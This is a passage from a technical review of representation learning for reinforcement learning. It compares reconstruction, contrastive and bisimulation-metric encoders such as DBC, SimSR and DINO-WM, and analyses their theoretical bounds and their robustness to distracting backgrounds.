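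Changing where the non-matching observations come from also helps. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, repeated the moving-dot test and added films of a real pendulum. When the non-matches came from other recordings, as is standard, the probe's error under strong fixed noise approached that of random guessing, and longer recordings didn't help on the dot videos. When the non-matches came from other moments of the same recording, the error stayed close to that of a network trained directly on the positions. The fixed noise was the same in matches and non-matches, so the network couldn't use it to tell them apart. Noise that changed over about the length of a recording still caused errors.

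This fix treats everything constant within a recording as irrelevant, which is often wrong. If a door stays locked for a whole recording, the lock doesn't help the encoder distinguish non-matches from that recording, so training doesn't reward encoding it. The same is true of a target that stays in one place for a whole episode. By contrast, "Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding", which introduced CPC, describes slow features as often the more interesting ones.

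Levy and colleagues also show that whether the latent state keeps a feature depends on how well it predicts other features, as well as on how slowly it changes. A traffic light that changes at random is hard to predict, but its colour helps to predict whether a cyclist will stop. In their experiments with simple image sequences, such a feature became easier to read from the latent state as it became more useful for predicting other features. They use the same theory to explain an earlier result, in which a latent-prediction encoder almost entirely lost a randomly changing cue that determined which action would earn a reward. The cue predicted nothing else in the image, and the training objective did not include the reward.

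None of the encoders in these slow-feature tests learned from rewards, so the results apply most directly to encoders that engineers train before they know the task.

### Strong and weak distractors

Sobal and colleagues' results favour reconstruction, but *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is less favourable to it. The paper compares reconstruction with *joint embedding*, which trains an encoder to give two altered versions of an image similar codes while keeping the codes of different images spread out, as CURL does. The theory covers linear networks and assumes that an image's useful features are separate from its irrelevant ones. In this setting, reconstruction is the safer choice when the irrelevant features vary little, and joint embedding is safer when they vary a lot.

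In the simplest case, the only alteration adds random variation to the irrelevant features. Suppose a background feature has four times the variance of the weakest useful feature. With unlimited data, reconstruction drops the background only if the added variation has more than three times the background's natural variance. Joint embedding drops it with any amount of added variation, because the background then differs between the two versions while the useful features don't. If the background varies less than the weakest useful feature, reconstruction drops it without any added variation. The pixel-area example follows the same rule, since a larger background contributes more variance.

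Neither method can make up for unsuitable alterations with more data, whereas a network trained on labelled images can. This need for suitable alterations also resolves the apparent conflict with the moving-dot results. Van Assel and colleagues' joint-embedding methods benefit when the alteration disturbs the irrelevant features, but Sobal and colleagues' pairs came from the same video and shared exactly the same fixed background, so it was never disturbed.

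Van Assel and colleagues tested the prediction on image classification with increasingly severe pixelation, noise and blur. From the mildest to the most severe level, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of an image, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which are joint-embedding methods. These networks only classified photographs, so the result supports the theory about features but provides little evidence about policies.

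### Agents with and without decoders

Early comparisons favoured decoders. In *Dream to Control* (2019), the first Dreamer did better with reconstruction than with a contrastive objective on most control tasks, and reward prediction alone was not enough. Agents without decoders have since caught up, and three comparisons from 2026 help explain how.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaced DreamerV3's reconstruction loss with prediction of the next image's encoding. The new agent was tested in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft whose score rewards an agent for unlocking many different achievements. Dreamer scored 14.5% with reconstruction and 16.2% with the replacement, a difference within the noise over seven runs. With neither loss it scored 3.2%, so the encoder needs some dense training signal, but not necessarily from pixels. Blocking the reward loss from training the new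 agent's representation lowered its score to 12.7%. Two earlier agents without decoders scored 7.3% and 4.7%. Dreamer with reconstruction collected more total reward than the new agent, 11.7 against 9.8.

Morihira and colleagues tested the pixel-area argument more directly. Their agent keeps the rest of Dreamer but replaces the decoder with a loss that makes the latent state predict the current image's code, while keeping the numbers in that prediction uncorrelated. It performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks. They then shrank the important objects in five control tasks, in one case making a ball one-twelfth of its usual size. On these modified tasks, their agent clearly outperformed DreamerV3, which is consistent with the argument. It also beat agents that rely on augmentation, and adding random shifts to its training made it much worse. Removing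 the decoder cut training time on one task from 7.0 to 4.4 hours.

Predicting codes also helped on memory tasks. Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, compared agents of equal size on four first-person navigation tasks, with 50 million steps and five seeds each. Their agent, which predicts the next image's code, beat both DreamerV3 and Morihira and colleagues' agent on all four tasks. It lost nearly all of the gain when trained to match the current image's code instead. But the agent also has an extra transformer that reads the history, and it failed when this transformer was removed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of removing the decoder.

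Bredis and colleagues then trained separate decoders on the frozen latent states to see what each agent had kept. Images decoded from their own agent's states showed the important objects consistently over time. In images decoded from Dreamer's states, the objects appeared briefly and then faded, even though Dreamer had trained on reconstruction. Training with a reconstruction loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the latent state keeps the objects a task needs.

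These agents were trained and tested in the same kind of environment, so the comparisons measure how well they learn but not how they cope with change. Morihira and colleagues suggest that their agent may also perform well despite moving backgrounds, but leave testing this to future work.

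## What do the theorems guarantee when the environment changes?

Most of the experiments so far tested agents in the kind of environment they trained in. Zhang and colleagues also give theoretical reasons to expect DBC to generalize, including a claim that its representations are robust to spurious correlations. Their theorems apply to an encoder whose latent distances match a bisimulation metric exactly or within a stated error. Their guarantees in a new environment depend on which observations must meet this condition and whether the training data could include them.

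### Bounds on value

The theory behind DBC uses a rescaled metric:

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ (1 − c) |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c W(d)(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

The constant c plays the part of the discount factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no distance exceeds 1. Ferns and colleagues proved that the optimal value V* changes no faster than the metric. If c is at least γ, then

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t) / (1 − c)

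In the five-room example with c = γ = 0.9, the red room and the locked room are 0.81 apart on this scale. Their values can therefore differ by at most 8.1, and they differ by exactly that much. For the hall and the charging room, which are 1 apart, the bound is ten times the actual difference in value.

A second result covers merging. Ferns and colleagues pick some seed states and group each with the states within ε of it, so that two states in a group are at most 2ε apart. The merged MDP averages the rewards and transitions within each group, and its optimal values V̄* satisfy

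|V*(s) − V̄*(group of s)| ≤ 2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c))

The factor 1/(1 − c) converts distance into value, and 1/(1 − γ) adds up the error over all future steps. Together they make the bound very sensitive to the discount factor.

| γ and c | Largest possible value | Bound for ε = 0.01 | ε needed to guarantee an error below 1% of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.0005 |
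| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 0.00005 |

DBC uses γ = 0.99. With that γ and ε = 0.01, the bound is 200, but all values lie between 0 and 100, so the bound excludes no possible error. A bound this loose doesn't show that merging does harm. On a five-by-five grid, Ferns and colleagues compared the true error with a tighter bound, based on the average distance within each group. The tighter bound was much closer to the true error than the simple formula was, and it followed the shape of the true error as ε grew, though it also became looser at higher γ.

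A learned encoder adds its own errors. Zhang and colleagues replace 2ε in the formula with 2ε + 2ℒ, where ℒ is the largest gap between latent distance and true distance over all pairs of states. An error of 0.01 on a single pair can add another 200 to the bound. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong use separate terms for errors in the distances, the reward estimates and the dynamics model, and take the worst case over states for each. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 in one state also adds 200. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had to assume that a unique metric exists for the 2-Wasserstein distance DBC uses. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) still uses worst-case error terms, but it proves that a unique metric exists for a wider family of transport distances, provided that the dynamics model never predicts anything outside the true state space.

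These bounds apply to what Ferns and colleagues call a "fixed, known MDP". In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) suggest treating several environments as unconnected regions of one large MDP. The bounds then apply to a new environment too, but the largest error now also covers pairs of states in a region the agent has never visited. Training data can show that the error is small on visited pairs, but they don't bound it on other pairs.

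DBC's version of the merging bound also has a flaw. Zhang and colleagues define their metric only for the optimal policy's actions, but they take the proof from Ferns and colleagues, whose metric covers the worst case over actions. The merging bound no longer holds after this change, though the bound on the difference between two states' values still does.

Suppose that in room A "left" leads to the charging room and "right" leads back to A, while in room B the actions are swapped. With γ = 0.9, both rooms have an optimal value of 9. The on-policy distance between them is zero because the optimal policy goes straight to the charger from either room. Merging them still lowers the optimal value to 8.18, because each action in the merged MDP reaches the charger only half the time. A robot that always chose "left" in the merged state would never leave room B. The worst-case metric avoids this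 mistake because it assigns the rooms a distance of 9 before rescaling.

DBC's critic networks would probably keep the representations of the two rooms distinct, since "left" has a different return in each, but that protection comes from value learning. The on-policy theorem of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong avoids the problem because its guarantee is weaker. It bounds the error in the value of the agent's current policy, but doesn't show that the agent can find a better policy using the merged representation.

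### The causal ancestors of reward

Two of Zhang and colleagues' theorems connect bisimulation to causation. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and the *causal ancestors* of reward are all the variables with a chain of arrows leading to it. In the pole-balancing task, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle. The velocities of the cart and pole affect their next position and angle, so all four variables are ancestors of reward. In a driving task, the clouds above the road are not ancestors of reward.

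Theorem 3 equates the groups of bisimilar states with the causal ancestors of current and future reward. By Theorem 4, a latent space with exact bisimulation distances contains information about all these ancestors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the representation should be robust to changes in anything that is not an ancestor, and that it should transfer to any new reward that depends on a subset of the same ancestors. For example, an encoder trained on walking should work for running, but not for picking up objects.

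The claim about transfer is too strong, because the proof shows only that changing an ancestor can make the distance positive, not that it always does. Suppose a robot earns reward while two switches are in the same position, and its only actions are to flip the first switch or do nothing. Both switches are ancestors of the reward, but "both on" and "both off" are bisimilar, because they give the same reward and flipping the first switch puts the switches in different positions in either case. An exact encoder therefore gives them the same latent state. If the new task is to keep the first switch on, the robot cannot tell from that latent state whether the switch is on, even though the new reward depends on just one of the old ancestors. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, transfer from walking to standing and running succeeded. Perhaps such symmetries matter little in those tasks, or DBC's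 other losses preserved the information that an exact encoder would discard.

The robustness proof holds for the metric because changing a non-ancestor variable leaves the distance at zero. For an agent to benefit, its encoder must also reproduce that zero for observations that break the training correlation. In the building where every open room is red and every locked room is blue, the encoder would have to represent a blue open room the same way as a red one, but the training data contain no blue open rooms. The theorem assumes exact distances everywhere, which excludes the failure that a spurious correlation would cause.

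Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, whose theorem is the basis for Theorem 3, are more cautious. They prove that keeping the causal ancestors gives a valid bisimulation in every environment of a family, under three assumptions:

- each observation can come from only one underlying state;
- given the present observation, the next values of different variables are independent of one another;
- each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable.

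They add that it may be impossible to learn the smallest such set of variables from one training environment. With several environments and suitable interventions, a method called *invariant causal prediction* can find this set by looking for variables whose relation to the target stays the same across environments.

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues tested this on a system of three numbers. The first two drift at random, and the third copies the previous value of the second, plus noise. The method compared data from three environments with different noise and selected the first two numbers. The researchers then set the third number to new values. A linear predictor that used only the selected numbers made no error, while the error of one trained on all three could grow without limit. DBC's loss does not compare environments in this way.

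The same paper also bounds how badly a learned dynamics model can predict in a new environment:

new error ≤ δ + 2L W(latent states in training, latent states in the new environment)

δ is the largest expected prediction error in training, and L limits how fast the dynamics change with the latent state. With δ = 0.01, L = 1 and distributions 0.05 apart, the expected prediction error in the new environment is at most 0.11. This bound is more useful than a worst case over all environments, because a sample of new observations would be enough to estimate the distance between the distributions.

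However, the theorem assumes that the encoder is a valid bisimulation across both environments. Suppose the encoder records only paint colour, half the rooms are open, and someone swaps the colours so that open rooms are blue and locked rooms are red. The mix of latent states stays the same, so the Wasserstein distance is zero, but the model's predictions about the doors are wrong in every room. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the encoder violates its assumption, but the violation could not be detected from data collected before the repainting.

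### Noise that evolves independently

The theory of distractors is on firmer ground. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, introduced the *exogenous block MDP*. "Block" means that each observation reveals the hidden state, which fog hiding the car ahead would prevent. "Exogenous" refers to the independence condition for distractors. With s for the task state and ξ for the noise, it reads

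P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) P(ξ′ | ξ), with reward R(s, a)

This excludes reward-correlated cues. If s and ξ start out independent and the policy ignores ξ, they remain independent at every later step, so knowing ξ doesn't help predict the reward. Brightness in the driving example does help, because it accompanies heavy traffic, so it can't be part of ξ. The colour of the walls around a robot can't be part of ξ either, because it changes when the robot moves to another room. A theorem about noise removal in exogenous block MDPs therefore covers distractors but not misleading cues.

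Luo and colleagues prove by induction that the exact bisimulation metric removes such noise. The metric is constructed in passes, starting with all distances at zero. Suppose that after some pass, any two observations with the same task state are still at distance zero. In the next pass, their rewards match for every action because reward doesn't depend on ξ. Their next task states also have the same distribution, so a shipping plan can match each next observation with one that shares its task state, and these pairs are at distance zero. The distance between the two original observations therefore stays at zero after every pass.

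This argument works even if the noise depends on the task state, as long as ξ has no effect on the reward or the next s. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues describe a relaxed setting of this kind, in which the next noise may depend on the current task state. For example, an indicator light might come on after a door opens. If the open door leads to a charger, the light accompanies reward, but it does not affect the exact metric. However, if the light never fails in training, the agent never records two observations that differ only in the light, so nothing forces the encoder to represent them alike.

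Brightness in the driving example is a harder case. If the car has no other clue to the time of day, brightness helps predict how traffic will develop. A metric that is correct for the training environment will then distinguish states by brightness, which will mislead the car when traffic no longer follows daylight.

Training data can supply the necessary pairs for ordinary distractors if the same robot pose appears against many backgrounds. The exact metric would also ignore backgrounds that never occurred in training, but Luo and colleagues point out that an agent has no reason to remove noise outside its training distribution. Whether a trained encoder ignores unseen backgrounds anyway has to be tested.

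Efroni and colleagues prove a result about learning from data for their algorithm, PPE, which recovers the task state using a generalization of inverse dynamics. If the task state evolves almost deterministically, the number of samples PPE needs depends on the number of task states, but not directly on the number of possible images or noise states. However, PPE is not a bisimulation method, and no comparable result supports DBC's distance loss.

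### Policies that depend on the noise

The noise-removal result needs an extra condition for on-policy metrics, which DBC and related methods approximate. Luo and colleagues prove that the on-policy bisimulation metric removes exogenous noise if the policy ignores that noise. Otherwise, the metric may keep the noise, even if the policy is optimal.

The counterexample uses two equally good actions with different immediate rewards. For example, suppose a robot can take a reward of 0.9 now or wait one step for a reward of 1, and neither choice leads to any further reward. With γ = 0.9, both actions are worth 0.9, so a policy that takes the immediate reward at noon and waits at dusk is optimal. The on-policy distance between the noon and dusk images is 1.8, because the immediate rewards differ by 0.9 and the next states are 1 apart, which adds 0.9 after discounting. An encoder that matched this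 distance would have to record the lighting. The exact metric puts the images at distance zero because it compares them under the same action.

This makes the on-policy guarantee somewhat circular. The metric removes noise such as lighting if the policy ignores it, and the policy must ignore it if the encoder has already removed it. But an encoder that keeps the lighting is also consistent with a policy that depends on it. Luo and colleagues use a similar example to correct a classic 2006 result, which held that bisimilar observations have the same value under any policy, but which fails for policies that act differently on two bisimilar observations.

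The counterexample may matter less for DBC than it first appears. DBC trains its policy with SAC, whose objective includes a bonus for keeping action choices random. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) notes that this type of objective has a unique optimal policy. That policy depends only on returns, which are the same for bisimilar observations, so it ignores the noise. But this is true only at the exact optimum. While the agent is still learning, its policy may depend on the lighting, and if it does, so does the metric that the encoder is approximating.

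### Moving the camera

Mahajan and Zhang also study changes that affect only an environment's appearance, as when someone moves a robot's camera. A *context* θ, such as the camera angle, determines how each state looks. Their method, robust conditional bisimulation (RCB), uses a simulator to render the same recorded state from two angles. It trains the encoder to map both views to the same latent state, and to make the latent distance between different states match their bisimulation distance, whether or not the views share an angle.

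RCB's merging bound has the same form as DBC's, 2(ε + δ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)), where δ is the largest distance error over all states and camera angles. It is therefore just as uninformative at γ = 0.99. Unlike DBC, RCB can obtain the pairs it needs, because the simulator can render any recorded state from any angle. The designers must know in advance that the camera may move, and the method gives the agent the camera angle as an input.

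Another theorem bounds the change in expected return when the agent assumes angle θᵢ but the images come from θⱼ:

change ≤ [ |A| + 2γ A_max L d(θᵢ, θⱼ) / (1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ)

A is the average *advantage* of the actions the agent now takes, meaning how much better or worse they are than its usual ones. A_max is the largest absolute value of this average in any state. L is the product of three limits on how fast the image changes with the angle, the latent state with the image, and the policy with the latent state. The paper prints A without the absolute value, which cannot be right, because with γ = 0 a shift that led to worse actions would make the bound negative.

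Suppose L is 1, the shift in angle is 0.01 and A_max is 1% of the largest possible value. With γ = 0.9, values range from 0 to 10 and the second term adds 0.18 to the bound. With γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100 and the same term adds 198.

This theorem holds for any encoder and policy whose outputs change smoothly with their inputs, including an encoder trained by reconstruction, and it doesn't use a bisimulation distance. A bisimulation loss might help by making the encoder less sensitive to the camera angle, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. The smoothness limit must also hold when an image from the new angle is paired with the old angle as input, a mismatch that doesn't occur in training.

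Another bound covers errors in the simulator's rewards and transitions, and again does not depend on the encoder. If both errors are at most 0.01, the return in the real environment can differ from the simulated return by up to 1 when γ = 0.9, and by up to 100, the whole range of possible returns, when γ = 0.99.

Mahajan and Zhang's experiments are more informative than these bounds. They trained agents on a simulated walking task with camera angles of up to 34 degrees to either side, then tested them at 45 degrees. RCB did better than DeepMDP and a reconstruction agent, although all three had equal access to the simulator. In a separate test, they removed the two losses that link different camera angles, leaving a method similar to DBC, and performance dropped significantly. The bisimulation loss alone was not enough for good generalization across camera angles, even though the exact metric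 does not depend on the camera.

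## Do they ignore irrelevant backgrounds?

The exact bisimulation metric ignores any background that has no effect on the task, but DBC, MICo and their relatives only approximate that metric, so only experiments can show whether their encoders do the same. In the usual test, a video plays behind a simulated robot, and researchers measure how much reward the agent still collects. DBC did well in the first such tests. Later, larger comparisons found that simpler agents do as well or better, and traced much of the benefit to self-prediction and normalization.

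### Drifting circles and natural video

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots that learn to walk, run, balance or spin objects. The agents saw only images, and each task had three backgrounds: the plain original, coloured circles that drifted without colliding, and clips of real video.

The agents compared with DBC included DeepMDP and SLAC, which learns a dynamics model through reconstruction. Two more agents kept DBC's architecture but replaced its distance loss, one with reconstruction and the other with contrastive predictive coding. On plain backgrounds, SLAC generally did best over ten seeds. The drifting circles lowered the other agents' performance but left DBC's steady, and with natural video DBC performed much better than the rest.

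The rival objectives, reconstruction and contrastive predictive coding, can both fill the latent state with information about a moving background, which is consistent with these results.

DBC might still have learned to ignore only the distractors it trained with. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained an agent with the circles, tested it with natural video, and compared it with an agent trained on the video. They conclude that DBC learns to ignore the background whatever it contains. But they ran this transfer test only with DBC, so it doesn't show that an encoder trained by reconstruction or self-prediction would transfer less well.

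Zhang and colleagues also did not run plain SAC on the control tasks, though it is an important baseline because DBC is SAC with extra losses. They included it only in their driving experiment, where they remark that it performed surprisingly well from raw images.

### Driving past clouds and shadows

The driving experiment used CARLA, a simulator with realistic images. The car had to drive as far as possible along a figure-of-eight highway in 1,000 time steps, among 20 other vehicles. Five roof cameras gave it a 300-degree view that included clouds, shadows, trees and buildings. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent with three seeds. The table shows averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps.

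| Measure | Plain SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance driven | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity (newton-seconds) | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

DBC drove farthest and steered least, while the reconstruction and contrastive versions did poorly. DBC succeeded in seven more episodes out of 100 than DeepMDP, a difference that could easily be chance. Its lead in distance is much larger than the standard errors of about 11 metres, but is based on only three seeds.

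DBC also crashed harder than DeepMDP, perhaps partly because it drove farther. Per metre driven, its crash intensity was about 15, compared with 18 for DeepMDP and 37 for SAC. The reward also gave the agents little reason to avoid hard impacts. It adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.0001 for each newton-second of impact, so a crash of 2,673 newton-seconds cancels the reward for 27 centimetres of progress, not counting any progress the car loses by stopping. An encoder that ignores clouds helps the car earn this reward, but it doesn't change how little the reward penalizes collisions.

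The agents were trained and tested on the same highway, so the experiment measures how well they learned despite the scenery. It provides little evidence about how they would drive in unfamiliar surroundings.

### A simpler agent does better

In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) judged DBC less favourably, although the team included DBC's lead author, Amy Zhang. Their deliberately simple baseline learned useful representations despite distracting backgrounds, without a behavioural distance, contrastive objective, data augmentation or world model.

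Luo and colleagues describe this baseline as a combination of reward prediction and self-prediction, much like DeepMDP. They report that it outperformed DBC in a study of six control tasks with distracting backgrounds and a set of Atari games. DBC also trains its encoder on both predictions, so if the two agents are otherwise comparable, adding the distance loss made the agent worse.

Tomar and colleagues tested only one metric method, DBC, which has known faults, such as latent distances that grow without limit. A newer method might have done better.

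### Five metrics and 370 configurations

Luo and colleagues, including Doina Precup, who co-invented the bisimulation metric, ran a much broader comparison. They tested five metric methods: DBC, the length-limited version of DBC by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, MICo, SimSR and RAP. They used plain SAC and DeepMDP as baselines, and all seven agents learned their policies with SAC. To focus on the distance losses, they left out the curiosity bonus and inverse dynamics that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had added to DBC, and gave SimSR one dynamics model instead of several.

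A configuration is one task with one kind of noise. In 230 of the 370 configurations, the agents received the robot's joint positions and speeds and random numbers. In the other 140, they received images in which the background, meaning everything except the robot, made up 92.6% to 99.7% of the pixels. Each agent trained for about two million steps, with 12 seeds for joint data and five for images.

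On joint data, SimSR did best on most tasks. In one of the harder tasks, a robot finger has to turn an object to a target angle. Luo and colleagues appended 32 random numbers to each observation and raised the numbers' standard deviation from 0.2 to 8. SAC's return fell from 775 to 178 out of a possible 1,000, and DeepMDP's fell from 846 to 168. SimSR's stayed at about 880. DBC scored about 100 at both noise levels, so noise was not the main reason for its low score.

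On images, RAP did best on most tasks, SAC and DeepMDP were competitive, and DBC came last overall, as it did on joint data. RAP's lead is poor evidence that distance losses help, because its published settings give the angle between latent states a weight of one millionth, which Luo and colleagues say almost disables metric learning. RAP also had latent states of 100 numbers, twice as many as most other agents, and lower learning rates.

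DBC's settings may have put it at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 for most agents, while Zhang and colleagues list rates of 0.00001 in their appendix. But DBC had also done worse than plain SAC in some tests in the papers that introduced MICo and the length limit, so poor settings in one study are unlikely to fully explain its weak results. DBC was also slower to train. On images, each of its updates took twice as long as SAC's, whereas DeepMDP's took 1.4 times as long.

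The comparison also casts doubt on the test used in most earlier studies. They usually played grayscale video behind the robot, even where their illustrations showed colour. Luo and colleagues found that this was not much harder than a plain background for agents such as SAC and DeepMDP. Success against a distractor is weak evidence for an auxiliary loss if an agent without one can also cope. PAMD's video test also compared it with what now looks like a weak baseline, a version of DBC.

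The hardest image background was random noise that changed at every step. This surprised Luo and colleagues, who have no firm explanation. An earlier study on Atari games found natural video harder than random noise, so the order of difficulty may depend on the task.

Rankings also changed from task to task. For example, RAP excelled at moving a two-jointed arm to a target, and MICo at steering a point mass. A study with only a few tasks can therefore favour one method by chance.

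### Measuring what the encoder ignores

An agent can earn a low return for many reasons, such as poor exploration, so return is only an indirect measure of whether its encoder ignores the background. Luo and colleagues therefore introduced the *denoising factor*, which they compute directly from the latent states.

They start from an observation that the agent has met, called the anchor. For each anchor they draw 16 positive examples, which show the same task state with new noise, and 16 negative examples, which are other observations from the agent's experience. If P is the average latent distance from anchors to positives and N is the average distance to negatives, then

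DF = (N − P) / (N + P)

If a new background moves a walking robot's latent state by 0.2 on average, and two randomly chosen observations are 1.0 apart, the denoising factor is (1.0 − 0.2)/(1.0 + 0.2), or 0.67. An encoder that ignores the background completely scores 1 because P = 0, while one that records only the background scores about 0 because a new background moves its latent state as far as a completely different observation would.

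A high denoising factor doesn't guarantee a useful encoder. An encoder that recorded only the angle of the robot's left knee would have a P of 0 and a denoising factor of 1, but the robot could not walk with so little information. The denoising factor reflects how much noise the encoder keeps but not how much task information it drops, so it needs to be read together with the return.

The score also depends on the policy, which determines the anchors. Two agents with equally good encoders can get different scores because they spend their time in different situations. A fair comparison of losses must therefore use the same policy for each.

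### How much does the distance loss contribute?

The methods that did well differ from DBC in more than their distances, so Luo and colleagues changed one component at a time. They began with layer normalization, which rescales each latent state. Most agents in the joint-data experiments had no such normalization, but SimSR scaled every latent state to length 1.

They added layer normalization to all seven agents and tested them on six tasks, with 32 random numbers of standard deviation 8. The figures below are each agent's average return over the six tasks.

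| Agent | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |
| DBC with length limit | 520 | 570 |
| Plain SAC | 435 | 546 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |

DeepMDP more than doubled its average and matched SimSR, even though DeepMDP has no distance loss. On the turning task described above, it rose from 168 to 926. SimSR did not improve, presumably because its own scaling already had the same effect. In the image experiments, removing layer normalization substantially reduced every method's performance.

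Self-prediction was the other important component. Luo and colleagues removed it from a basic version of SimSR, whose distance loss works without it, and found that it had been crucial to SimSR's success. They also gave the length-limited DBC two features from other metric methods, a loss less sensitive to outliers and a slowly moving target encoder, but these brought only modest gains.

Another test used a fixed random matrix to mix the noise into the joint readings instead of appending it, so every input contained some of both. An encoder could still recover the joint readings exactly by inverting the matrix, but it could no longer succeed by ignoring certain inputs. All the agents got much worse as the noise grew, even with layer normalization. DeepMDP and SimSR held up best.

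In the most direct test of the distance loss, researchers trained two encoders side by side. One belonged to an ordinary SAC agent, which collected the experience. The other learned from the same experience using only a distance loss, and no policy used its output. When a distance loss required a dynamics model, the researchers did not use that model's errors to update the encoder. The same type of agent chose the actions in every run, so differences in the denoising factor come from the losses, not the policies.

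On the same six tasks, the distance losses alone removed some noise, but self-prediction alone removed more. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction made little further difference. Layer normalization substantially improved the encoders trained on self-prediction but helped the distance-trained ones only modestly. Encoders that Luo and colleagues trained on both a distance loss and self-prediction generally did no better than those trained on self-prediction alone.

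That last result is strong evidence against the idea that these encoders ignore distractors because of their distance losses. But the noise in these six tasks changed independently at every step, so self-prediction could easily filter it out. A distance loss might help more with predictable distractors, such as slowly drifting clouds.

MICo's denoising factor stayed low in this test. Luo and colleagues attribute this to MICo's non-zero self-distances, but that can't be the whole explanation. They computed the denoising factor from straight-line distances between latent states. For two images of the same state, that distance would be zero if MICo's encoder fitted its target perfectly, so a poor fit is a more likely cause.

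### Backgrounds that never appeared in training

The results so far from Luo and colleagues all come from training and testing with the same noise. They also ran 56 image configurations with new backgrounds at test time. Their video clips were filmed on car journeys, with 817 used for training and 90 for testing. Each training environment played about 1,000 frames from four or five clips, and ten environments ran in parallel.

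When the backgrounds were still images, every agent struggled with new ones. A single image stayed behind the robot throughout training, so the agent never saw the same pose against two backgrounds. Without such pairs, a distance loss could not train the agent to treat the background as irrelevant.

Agents generalized better with video, which shows similar poses against many backgrounds. With grayscale clips, even plain SAC lost little reward when the clips changed, so Luo and colleagues question whether this popular test requires a metric loss. Reward fell considerably more with new colour clips. SAC and DeepMDP remained competitive with the metric methods throughout. Variety in the training backgrounds therefore seems to matter more than a metric loss.

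These results come from simulated robots, mostly learning to move around, and from agents built on SAC. The researchers leave other kinds of tasks and other learning algorithms to future work.

### Adding a bisimulation encoder to a pretrained model

A pretrained image encoder is another source of variety, because it was trained on many photographs. DINO-WM, the planner that Toso and colleagues set out to improve, uses such an encoder. The planner receives an image of the goal and searches for actions that it predicts will bring the latent state close to that of the goal image.

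In PointMaze, a ball has to roll through a maze to a target. Toso and colleagues trained DINO-WM and their bisimulation version of it on the original background and changed the background only in the test. They also trained DINO-WM with *domain randomization*, giving 40% of the training data new background colours and gradients. A fourth model used the bisimulation loss but learned its image encoder from scratch. The table converts each model's success rate into successes out of 50 attempts.

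| Background | DINO-WM | DINO-WM with domain randomization | Bisimulation encoder | Bisimulation encoder without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 41 | 39 | 34 |
| Slight change | 36 | 41 | 40 | 22 |
| Colour gradient | 30 | 41 | 38 | 35 |
| Large colour change | 28 | 34 | 43 | 13 |
| Large colour gradient | 24 | 32 | 39 | 18 |
| Moving dots | 39 | 41 | 41 | 32 |
| Average change from original | −21.5% | −7.8% | +3.1% | −29.4% |

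DINO-WM clearly did worse with new colours, but the bisimulation encoder did not. The bisimulation encoder's slight improvement under new backgrounds is probably chance, since a count out of 50 can easily vary by three in either direction. Its advantage over domain randomization comes entirely from the two largest colour changes, where it succeeded in 82 of 100 attempts and domain randomization succeeded in 66. In the other three tests, domain randomization had 123 successes and the bisimulation encoder had 119. Domain randomization did worst on the large gradient, which was outside the range of backgrounds it had trained with.

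PushT is a harder task, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Toso and colleagues trained both models on only 1,000 samples. With the original background, the bisimulation encoder succeeded in 36% of attempts and DINO-WM in 48%. New backgrounds and moving dots reduced the bisimulation encoder's success rate by an average of 7.8%, to about 33%, and DINO-WM's by an average of 47.6%, to about 25%.

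The percentage drops in success make the difference look larger than it was. Under the two milder changes, DINO-WM lost 21% of its successes but still succeeded in 38% of attempts, compared with 36% for the bisimulation encoder. The bisimulation encoder's real advantage came with large colour changes and moving dots. With moving dots, it succeeded in about 30% of attempts, compared with 12% for DINO-WM.

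Several details suggest that the bisimulation loss is only partly responsible for these results. In PointMaze, the success rate of the version without pretrained features fell by 29.4% on average, more than ordinary DINO-WM's did. The version with pretrained features also relied on an extra variance loss, which forces the latent states to vary except along the direction most closely linked to the background. After 50 epochs with the bisimulation loss and an ordinary variance loss, the latent states for the same position still differed noticeably between backgrounds. They moved closer together after the researchers switched to the special variance loss and trained for another 40 epochs. The extra training may also have helped, but the bisimulation loss had not been enough in the first 50 epochs.

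This is expected, because with a single background in the training data, the bisimulation loss never compares the same position on two different backgrounds. The same was true in the still-image experiments of Luo and colleagues. The pretrained encoder and the special variance loss add information about backgrounds that is missing from the maze data.

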